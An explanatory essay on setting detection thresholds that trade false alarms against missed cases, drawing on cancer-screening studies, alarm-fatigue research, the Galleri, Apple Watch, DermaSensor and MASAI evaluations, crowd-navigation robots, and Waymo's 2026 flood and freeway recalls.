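Designers often object that they don't know F and M. Vickers and colleagues reply that a model is then no use for making decisions. If a model puts a man's risk of cancer at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, nobody can say whether he needs a biopsy. Their reply explains why anyone who uses a detector needs to decide how many false alarms a missed case is worth, but it doesn't give the number.

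A rough estimate is often enough. In the invented programme, someone who thinks a missed cancer is worth between 30 and 300 false alarms should choose B, and narrowing the range would not change that. Uncertainty matters only if the range includes a point where the best policy changes, such as 14.9. When the model is not yet tied to one threshold, analysts can average its performance over several. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, amounts to an average over every threshold from 0 to 100%. Critics objected that no clinician would consider many of those thresholds, so Flores and colleagues derived a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

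Weighing the errors is harder when people disagree about how many false alarms a missed case is worth. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. The "enhanced" scan found one extra cancer for every 5,000 people screened, and the researchers kept raising the number of false alarms that came with it. Each false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, which participants were told perforates the bowel once in 500 times. The median professional accepted up to 1,250 extra false alarms for the extra cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered, which would mean eight or nine perforated bowels.

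Taken literally, even the professionals' answer implies that everyone should skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. With cancer in 0.2% of the people screened, that policy would produce only 499 false alarms per cancer found, which is within the number the professionals said they would accept. Some participants might have welcomed the policy, but the researchers didn't ask, and it seems unlikely that everyone who gave such answers would have.

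Answers also vary widely between surveys. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* reports on a survey of 479 people in the US, in which 63% would accept 500 false positives for each life saved and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, participants would accept only 205 more false positives for one life saved. That is far fewer than Boone's patients accepted for finding a single bowel cancer. Finding a cancer doesn't always save a life, so people should, if anything, accept more false positives per life saved than per cancer found. The diseases and follow-up tests differ, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

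A system can accommodate some of this variation by reporting a probability instead of a verdict, so that each patient can apply a different threshold. In the heart-drug example, a patient who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack should take the drug only if their risk is above 20%, rather than 10%. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a similar proposal for medical guidelines. Doctors would recommend treatment to everyone above one risk level and advise against it below a second, lower level. Between the two, the choice could depend on the patient's preferences.

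That still requires patients to have preferences. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare* that AI is good at predicting outcomes but much less suited to working out how a patient values them, partly because many patients haven't formed a view. They expect doctors to spend more of their time helping patients form one. This doesn't help a screening programme that has to use one threshold for everybody, or a car with several passengers, because someone has to choose the ratio for the whole group.

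### Harms that people will not trade

Some people reject the idea of an exchange rate. In the study by Boone and colleagues, 30 of the 122 participants whose answers could be analysed preferred the more sensitive scan for cancer however many false alarms it raised. Women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, had a similar but less absolute view. They wanted the AI set to be highly sensitive, and thought it better for more women to go through the anxiety of a false alarm than for one cancer to go undetected.

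The usual reply is that a hospital that refuses to name an exchange rate still uses one. Any threshold it sets implies a limit on the false alarms it will accept per cancer, and the calculation from the ROC slope gives a rough figure for that limit. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who wants a working detector without an exchange rate.

A hospital can choose a threshold without believing that some number of frightened women equals one death, so choosing one does not show that the harms share a common scale. Whether many small harms can add up to one grave harm is a moral question that the arithmetic does not settle.

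When participants accepted even the largest number of false alarms, the researchers showed them extra slides on the possible harms. Of the 47 who had done so in the cancer questions, 16 then changed their minds. The others hold a consistent position, but if no number of false alarms outweighs a missed cancer, the threshold is zero, and the programme should drop the detector and send everyone for a colonoscopy.

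### Alarm fatigue

The threshold formula treats each alarm as a separate event with a fixed penalty. But people who hear many false alarms may stop responding, so an extra false alarm can also make the next real one less useful. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, define alarm fatigue as a loss of responsiveness, with sensory overload and emotional strain, after repeated exposure to alarms that are frequent or need no action.

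Alarm fatigue could reverse the choice between the two settings. Suppose that doctors follow up every alarm under Setting A, but under Setting B they are so tired of false alarms that they dismiss some at random. If they dismiss three in eight alarms, B leads to treatment for only 500 of its 800 flagged cancers, the same number as A, but with more false alarms. Designers can allow for this by comparing whole policies, including how people respond to each, instead of weighing each alarm separately, but they need to know how strong the effect is.

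For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care and 99% of those on the general ward. The researchers timed how long nurses who were out of the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms. In intensive care, the median response time was 1.6 minutes when the child's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 16 minutes after 80 or more.

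The last figure is based on only 27 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, although the slowest responses became much slower. Most of the needless alarms in intensive care correctly reflected the child's condition, as did about three-quarters of all alarms there, so better discrimination between true and false readings would not have removed most of the needless alarms.

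A much larger study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker effect across 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and every 128 additional alarms an hour added one second. For low-severity alarms the median was 132 seconds, and it took only 4.8 additional alarms an hour to add a second. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when there were many, which suggests that grading alarms by severity may help.

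Newer monitoring systems have the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect bleeding in the skull. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two said they trusted it when it disagreed with their first impression. If they behave as they answered, the tool will do little to correct their mistakes.

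Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than would otherwise be expected. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes, because the two effects would roughly cancel out.

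Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people there took protective action, and people had little idea what that share was. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The study depends on what people remembered doing, and Simmons and Sutter's depends on differences between places that may have other causes. A designer can't apply a figure for alarm fatigue from either study to a cancer clinic or a car, and would have to measure how the people who receive those alarms respond.

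## Medical detectors set to avoid false alarms

Galleri is a blood test that looks for signs of more than 50 types of cancer in people who feel well. Its maker, the American company GRAIL, set it to raise very few false alarms. In its largest trial, the test missed about two-thirds of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year.

The test examines fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. Tumour DNA carries unusual patterns of methylation, chemical tags that help switch genes on and off. A laboratory sequences the fragments, and a machine-learning classifier uses the patterns to predict whether cancer is present and, if so, where in the body it began.

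*Detecting Cancer Signal Across Multiple Cancers With One Blood Draw* (Klein, Richards and colleagues, 2021) describes a blood test whose developers fixed the false-alarm rate first and accepted whatever sensitivity came with it. They trained the classifier to reach a specificity of 99.4%, then locked it before trying it on 4,077 new people, 2,823 of whom had cancer. In the new group, specificity was 99.5%, or about six false alarms among the 1,254 people without cancer, and sensitivity was 51.5%. Setting A in the invented screening programme has almost the same figures.

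The case Klein and colleagues make for the test suggests why GRAIL aimed for such high specificity, although they don't say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one cancer. GRAIL intended Galleri to be used alongside mammograms and other existing screening, so a mammogram might still find a breast cancer that Galleri missed. Klein and colleagues also estimated that 44% of Galleri's alarms would be real among people aged 50 to 79, a larger share than for existing screening tests. Because so few of the people screened have cancer, only a test that rarely flags healthy people could reach that share.

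The journal article on the same study, *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (2021), gives sensitivity by cancer stage, from stage I (a small local tumour) to stage IV (a tumour that has spread to distant organs). The counts come from Klein and colleagues.

| Stage | Cancers | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 849 | 143 | 16.8% |
| II | 703 | 284 | 40.4% |
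| III | 566 | 436 | 77.0% |
| IV | 618 | 557 | 90.1% |

Small tumours release little DNA, so a test with a strict threshold misses many of the cancers that are easiest to treat. Sensitivity also varied by organ. The test detected 113 of 135 pancreatic cancers, but only 160 of 524 breast cancers and 47 of 420 prostate cancers.

### The NHS-Galleri trial

GRAIL funded a trial with England's National Health Service to test whether yearly testing leads to earlier cancer diagnosis. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports that the trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 with no symptoms of cancer. They gave blood three times, about a year apart, and a randomly chosen half had the Galleri test. The main aim was to see whether that half would have fewer stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 types of cancer. Levin-Scherz's *Grail multicancer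 early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (2026) reports that the researchers expected a fall of 20%.

The test raised as few false alarms as its makers had promised. It gave 1,801 positive results, 0.91% of all tests, and doctors confirmed cancer in 937 of them, or about half. Specificity was 99.55%. Sensitivity across all cancers was 30.7%, below the 51.5% of the earlier study, in which many participants had cancers that had already caused symptoms.

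These figures imply about 2,100 missed cancers and 864 false alarms. A lower threshold with a specificity of 95% would have produced about 9,700 false alarms in the same number of tests. If it had found another 600 cancers, there would have been about 15 extra false alarms for each one, which some people would accept. But the trial reports only one point on the ROC curve, so its results don't show how many more cancers a lower threshold would find.

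The trial missed its main goal. People who had the test received a stage III or IV diagnosis 1.03 times as often as those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The true effect could plausibly range from an 8% reduction to a 14% increase, but a 20% reduction is very unlikely.

The results for separate stages were more encouraging. Among the 12 cancers, stage IV diagnoses were 9% lower in the first round of testing, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third. Diagnoses at stages I and II rose by 16%. Stage III diagnoses rose too, especially in the first round, and cancelled out the fall at stage IV. According to the NHS-Galleri website, screening also found four times as many cancers in the tested group, and fewer people learned they had cancer during an emergency.

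The reports disagree about whether the fall in stage IV cancers was statistically significant. Levin-Scherz says it was not. LabMedica calls it nominally significant, giving a ratio of 0.86 with a confidence interval from 0.744 to 0.998, which just excludes 1, the value for no effect. Researchers who examine several outcomes will sometimes find an apparent effect by chance, so a borderline secondary result in a trial that missed its main goal needs confirmation.

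GRAIL's chief scientific officer, Harpal Kumar, told LabMedica that stage III diagnoses probably rose because the test caught some cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and found others while similar cancers in the comparison group were still undiagnosed. If so, the comparison group should catch up as its undiagnosed cancers cause symptoms. If it never does, some of the extra cancers in the tested group may have been ones that would never have caused problems. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with another 12 months of data, which should help distinguish these possibilities.

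Even a clear fall in late-stage cancer might not mean fewer deaths. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* quotes a researcher who studied how the two are related in five cancers that already have screening tests, and who doubts that the findings extend to a test covering many other types at once. GRAIL stands by its choice to measure late-stage cancer and replies that the analysis concerns screening for single cancers. Measuring deaths directly will take several more years.

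The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Nature Medicine* in September 2026 (Gibbs, *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, 2026). Levin-Scherz quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial's answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening: "an unambiguous 'no'". That same month, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered whether the agency should approve the test for people aged 50 and over. According to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026), they voted 10–0 that the test is safe, 6–4 that it is effective and 7–2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks.

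The panel's support was hesitant. In ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026), one member, Victor van Berkel, says, "Perhaps my yes is a hopeful rather than an accurate one." The panel also objected to the phrase "early detection", because GRAIL had not shown that the test was effective at detecting cancer early. The editorial and the vote conflict less than they seem to, because a health service that offers a test to everyone needs evidence that the whole programme does good, while a regulator may let individuals choose a test whose benefit is still uncertain. The FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. MedTech Dive reports that GRAIL expects approval in the first part of 2027.

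The FDA's chief reviewer told the panel that a test that misses two in three cancers gives many patients false reassurance. Diana Zuckerman of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research feared that people with a negative result would wait longer to see a doctor about symptoms. If they do, patients whose cancer the test missed are worse off than if they had not been tested. The fall in emergency diagnoses suggests that such delays did not outweigh the test's benefits in the trial, although trial participants may be more careful about their health than people who buy the test.

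### Apple's blood pressure alerts

In September 2025, Apple introduced an alert on its watches for hypertension, or chronic high blood pressure. The watch's optical sensor records how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat, not blood pressure itself. A machine-learning model scores the recordings, and the watch notifies the wearer if the average score over 30 days passes a threshold. Apple (2025) explains that its developers used a ROC curve to choose a threshold that would "prioritize high specificity" while still notifying a significant share of people with hypertension.

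To validate the feature, Apple recruited people with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore the watch and measured their blood pressure with an arm cuff twice a day for 30 days. Apple got usable data from 1,863 of them.

| Average blood pressure | People | Alerts | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
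| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension (41.2% sensitivity) and did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without it (92.3% specificity). Apple says the watch notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the sensitivity.

Apple's main defence is that the alert is neither a screening test nor a diagnosis. The feature runs in the background on an ordinary consumer product and reaches people who may not be checking their blood pressure. Even a small false-alarm rate affects many people at that scale. A rate of 7.7% means 77,000 false alerts for every million users without hypertension. Apple adds that many of these alerts go to people with elevated blood pressure, who may benefit from talking to a doctor. This group received 53 of the 99 false alerts in the study. The watch displays a notice during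 set-up that it will not notify everyone who has hypertension, to discourage users from taking the lack of an alert as reassurance.

The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* describes an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* that applied Apple's results to a national survey of American adults who were unaware of having high blood pressure. The researchers estimated the probability of high blood pressure before the watch gave any information, after an alert and after no alert.

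| Group | Before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Adults aged 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

The pattern follows from the two error rates. The watch alerts 41.2% of people with hypertension and 7.7% of people without it, so an alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.3. It gives no alert to 58.8% of people with hypertension and 92.3% of people without it, so the absence of an alert lowers the odds by only about a third. When a detector has high specificity and low sensitivity, an alert is informative but its absence is not, and the absence is least reassuring where the disease is common. The University of Pennsylvania, where one of the researchers works, warns that the absence of an alert could create false confidence.

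A person over 60 should have their blood pressure checked with a cuff whether or not they get an alert. Even without one, their chance of hypertension is 34%, which is more than enough to justify a painless reading, and the guidelines that the University of Utah cites recommend a yearly check for everyone from the age of 40. The alert can help only if it prompts someone who would otherwise have skipped the check.

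The absence of an alert could also cause harm by persuading people to skip a blood pressure check. Suppose that half of the people with undiagnosed hypertension would soon have had a check without the watch, and that everyone who receives an alert gets one. Of every 100 such people, the watch alerts 41, and about 20 of them have a check they would otherwise have missed. Of the 59 it doesn't alert, about 30 were going to have a check anyway. The watch increases the number of people checked unless about 70% of those 30 skip their check because they received no alert. If 80% of people would have had a check without the watch, the gain disappears when only about one in six of those who receive no alert skip a check they had planned. The feature is therefore most useful to people who rarely see a doctor, and riskier for those who already have regular checks. The most important number here is how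 many people change their plans, and the *JAMA* analysis did not measure it.

A lower threshold would catch more people with hypertension and make the absence of an alert more informative. The follow-up for a false alarm is mild, so Apple's preference for specificity is harder to justify medically than GRAIL's. Apple may still have good reason to fear that users would ignore or switch off a feature that often worried them needlessly.

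### Why screening programmes avoid false alarms

People who see a doctor about a lump or a cough want an explanation for it, but a screening programme invites people who feel well. In NHS-Galleri, more than 98% of the tests were on people who had no cancer diagnosis in the following year. These people had little to gain from the test except peace of mind, but a false alarm could send them for scans or a biopsy.

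The harm of a false alarm depends on what follows it. A user who gets an alert from the watch can check it with a borrowed blood-pressure cuff, but doctors have to search for a tumour after a positive Galleri result. The test predicts where the cancer began, which helps guide the search, and this prediction was right 92.5% of the time in the trial. When the alarm is false, there is no tumour to find, and doctors have to decide when to stop looking.

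False alarms also take up doctors' time, which can harm patients who never had the test. Epocrates, a medical information service, describes a 2026 study in *JAMA* that linked the NHS-Galleri trial to modest diagnostic delays. The study compared how many patients with suspected cancer waited more than 28 days for an answer in the eight English regions that took part in the trial and the 13 that did not. Real alarms also create work, so false ones can't explain all of the delay, but ten times as many false alarms would probably have made the delays longer.

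Repeated screening increases a person's chance of a false alarm. The Galleri test had a false-alarm rate of 0.45% per test in the trial, so about one in 80 people who took it received a false alarm over the three rounds. Mammograms have a higher false-alarm rate, and women are screened with them for decades.

### Overdiagnosis

A correct alarm can also do harm. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, because it grows very slowly or because the patient would die of something else first. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers these are, so they offer treatment for nearly every cancer they find, and some patients go through surgery, radiotherapy or drug treatment they didn't need.

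Breast screening shows the size of these harms. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended that women have a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. The modelling behind that advice estimated that if 1,000 women followed it throughout, screening would avert 8.2 deaths from breast cancer but cause 1,376 false alarms, more than one per woman on average, and 14 overdiagnosed cancers. The task force's 2016 estimates for the same schedule were 213 unnecessary biopsies and eight deaths averted. Each death averted therefore comes with roughly 170 false alarms, 27 unnecessary biopsies and 1.7 overdiagnosed cancers.

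The last figure is the least certain. The task force's models produced estimates from 4 to 37 overdiagnosed cancers per 1,000 women, and an independent British review in 2012 estimated three for every death averted. Researchers can't observe overdiagnosis in any single patient, so they infer it from a lasting excess of cancers among screened women. Their estimates depend on how long they follow the women and which groups they compare.

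Overdiagnosis makes finding a cancer less valuable on average, which raises the probability at which an alarm is worthwhile. Suppose that missing a harmful cancer is as bad as 15 false alarms, that one in five of the cancers a detector finds would have been harmless, and that treating a harmless cancer is as bad as 10 false alarms. On average, finding a cancer is then worth 10 false alarms (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10). By the threshold formula, doctors should act when the probability of cancer exceeds 9.1%, compared with 6.25% if there were no overdiagnosis.

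Sensitivity doesn't reflect this problem, because it counts every overdiagnosed cancer as a success. A detector that found more harmless tumours and no more dangerous ones would score higher. Some of Galleri's misses may therefore be less serious than they look. The test found only 11% of the prostate cancers in the 2021 study, but many prostate cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. If most of the missed ones were harmless, missing them spared men needless treatment. The stage I cancers it missed in other organs are more worrying, since many of them would have become dangerous.

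### A skin-cancer detector set to catch nearly everything

The makers of DermaSensor, a handheld skin-cancer detector that the FDA authorised in January 2024, chose the opposite kind of threshold. A family doctor holds the device against a mole or patch of skin that already looks suspicious. It shines light into the skin, and an algorithm analyses the returning light and recommends either further investigation or monitoring.

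Of the 1,579 skin lesions in the main study, 224 were cancers. The device flagged 95.5% of the cancers but cleared only 20.7% of the harmless lesions. It found about 214 cancers, missed 10 and raised about 1,075 false alarms, or about five for every cancer found. In the NHS-Galleri trial, the Galleri test raised fewer than one false alarm for every cancer it found.

The difference in setting makes sense. About 14% of the lesions were cancers, compared with about 1.5% of the people tested in each round of NHS-Galleri. The usual follow-up is a visit to a skin specialist and perhaps a small biopsy under local anaesthetic, while a missed melanoma, the most dangerous kind of skin cancer, can spread and kill.

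The device flags four-fifths of harmless lesions. Compared with sending every suspicious lesion to a specialist, it spares about 280 patients an unnecessary visit but misses 10 cancers, so it is the better policy only if a missed skin cancer is less bad than 28 false alarms. Family doctors don't refer every suspicious lesion, however. In a separate study of 108 doctors, seeing the device's results made them more cautious. The share of skin cancers they failed to refer fell from 18% to 9%, and they referred more harmless lesions.

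### Finding more cancers without more false alarms

In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could improve on this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women. Half had standard double reading and half had AI-supported reading.

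The AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked any suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. This resembles the rule for handing uncertain cases to a person, except that at least one radiologist read every scan. A second reader adds little when a mammogram almost certainly shows nothing, so the system reserved second readings for scans where they were more likely to matter. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

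Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lowering the threshold alone would normally have produced more false alarms as well as finding more cancers. The AI-supported readers found more cancers at the same false-alarm rate, so their ROC curve was better. Their scans had both the routing and the marks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

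The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 82 cases compared with 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and they did. They did not show that it reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

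The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Based on the published percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 would have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer. Later mammograms would probably have found most of the rest in the comparison group, but some may have been overdiagnosed. It is reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers, with no similar gain for cancers still confined to the place where they began, and that the AI group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers.

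The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that studies of later screening rounds and of cost are still needed. If the total number of cancers found in the comparison group catches up in those rounds, the AI mostly found cancers earlier. If the AI group's excess persists, that would point to overdiagnosis, which would not show up in the trial's unchanged specificity.

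## Vehicles that refuse hazardous roads

When a driverless car refuses a road, its passenger still needs to get somewhere, so whether the refusal makes anyone safer depends on how they get there instead. During 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept its cars off flooded roads, off freeways and at times out of whole cities.

### How a car comes to refuse a road

A robotaxi plans its trips on a detailed map, so engineers can rule out a hazardous street before any trip begins by removing it from the map. This suits hazards that stay in one place, such as an underpass that floods every winter. However, the car will also avoid the underpass in dry weather until somebody restores it to the map.

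Weather limits are more flexible. The operator bars its cars from driving in certain conditions, such as heavy rain on fast roads, and the cars then stay out of a district or city for some hours when a forecast or rain reading shows those conditions. Like a map exclusion, a weather limit sets one threshold for a whole group of roads. Every passable street in the closed area is a false alarm, and the car's cameras can't correct it because the car doesn't go there during the closure.

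Once the car is on the road, software called the planner chooses its path. Many planners generate a set of candidate paths, estimate the probability of a collision on each and discard those whose probability exceeds a fixed limit. They then pick the remaining path that makes the best progress. Engineers call this chance-constrained planning. The limit does not depend on how important the journey is, so a car taking a sick passenger to hospital would reject the same path as a car taking someone to lunch.

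A planner can be stricter than its risk limit suggests because of how it estimates risk. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of collision, and the planner checks a path at 20 moments, each with a 0.1% chance. A common shortcut is to add these chances, which gives 2%, so the planner rejects the path. The true chance can't exceed this sum, but it can be much lower. If all 20 figures depend on the same uncertainty, such as whether a dark shape is a cyclist or a shadow, the true chance may be close to 0.1%.

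When no path meets the limit, the vehicle usually stops. Stopping adds little risk on a quiet street, but a stationary car on a freeway is a hazard. A planner that treats stopping as risk-free will stop too often.

### The freezing robot

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the extreme case in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), which is about robots that have to get through a crowd. Once the crowd is dense enough, an ordinary planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless manoeuvres, even though a clear path usually exists and a person in the same spot would walk through.

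Part of the trouble is that such planners forecast each pedestrian's movement separately, and the forecasts become vaguer the further ahead they go. Someone two metres away could be almost anywhere nearby in a few seconds, so the planner treats that whole area as possibly occupied. With enough people, these areas join up and block the way.

Other researchers had therefore tried to sharpen the forecasts or cap the uncertainty. Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not help. If a line of people walks shoulder to shoulder towards the robot and the planner predicts that they will all keep straight on, it will find no gap, however precise its forecasts of their paths. Real people would shift a little to let the robot past, as they do for each other.

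Their own planner predicts the movements of the robot and the crowd together, so it treats a path as open if people would probably make room for the robot. They tested it on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, and it chose paths at least as good as the pedestrians' own. A planner with capped uncertainty was still highly overcautious.

Trautman and Krause, with Jeremy Ma and Richard Murray, later tested the idea on a real robot in a university cafeteria. In the 488 runs they report in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), a planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. Being cautious about each pedestrian did not make the robot safer, probably because a robot that hesitates or swerves in a crowd gets in people's way.

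Raising a frozen robot's risk limit or modelling how people make room for it would get it moving, but only the modelling would improve its estimates. However, a robot that relies on people to step aside may hit someone who hasn't noticed it.

### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A more sensitive water detector would not have prevented this, because the car had already detected the hazard. The fault was in the car's response, because on faster roads it could slow down without stopping.

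The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where fast roads were more likely to flood. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software or limits remotely, so a recall of this kind does not send them back to a garage. NHTSA recorded the restrictions as an interim remedy and told the company to file an amended report describing the final one.

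The restrictions are easy to defend as a stopgap. Waymo could apply them to the whole fleet within hours, whereas teaching the cars to judge floodwater might take months, and keeping people out of deep water is worth losing a few rides. The restrictions become harder to defend the longer they last, because the lost rides add up while the cars get no better at distinguishing a puddle from a flood.

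### Cones, closed lanes and the wrong priorities

In May Waymo suspended service in several cities and took its cars off freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the freeway problem began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

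According to the same filing, the cars went in because they failed to recognise the construction zone, because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo didn't identify the other hazards or say how many of the 13 entries each cause explained.

An invented example shows how the second cause could work. Many planners add up penalties for the different dangers of each manoeuvre and choose the one with the lowest total. Suppose a car comes up quickly behind a slow truck, next to a lane closed by cones where people are working on foot. If braking hard behind the truck carries a penalty of 8 and crossing the cones a penalty of 5, the car crosses the cones at speed, towards the workers.

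Here, overcaution about one hazard makes the car incautious about another. To fix this, engineers have to change the ratio between the two penalties, because making the car more careful in general wouldn't help. If they doubled every penalty, braking would score 16 and crossing the cones 10, so the car would still cross. Waymo changed the ratio with an update that gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. The update also improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

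Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. According to the filing, the return to freeways began on 25 June, but press reports put it a month later, including Holt (2026), *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, published on 29 July. The dates may differ because the cars went back first and most passengers later.

### California's freeway ban

In the autumn, Waymo's cars started driving into closed freeway lanes again, doing so eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that on 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked closed with cones.

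In a different kind of incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer blocked it. During a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back from an accident or debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that drivers who have never seen one usually work out that they should stay behind the police.

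On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It announced the ban on 17 November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By then Waymo had paused freeway rides everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

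Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who then moved out of its view. Waymo had already fixed that fault, but at the end of the month it was still working on the first and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

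The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them, despite the corrections that followed the May incidents. It cited three cars that entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates these entries to 5 November, the day before the software update, but the recall lists three entries on 9 November, after the update. If these were the same three cars and the later date is right, the DMV's case is stronger, because the update had failed within days.

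Regulators had other reasons to doubt that an update would fix the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into Waymos that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix.

Waymo replied that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is true and somewhat reassuring, but 11 entries are too few to show that the danger was small. Even if each entry had carried a 24% chance of a collision, all 11 would still have avoided one about one time in 20. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because three cars that enter the same closure on the same night are hardly three independent tests.

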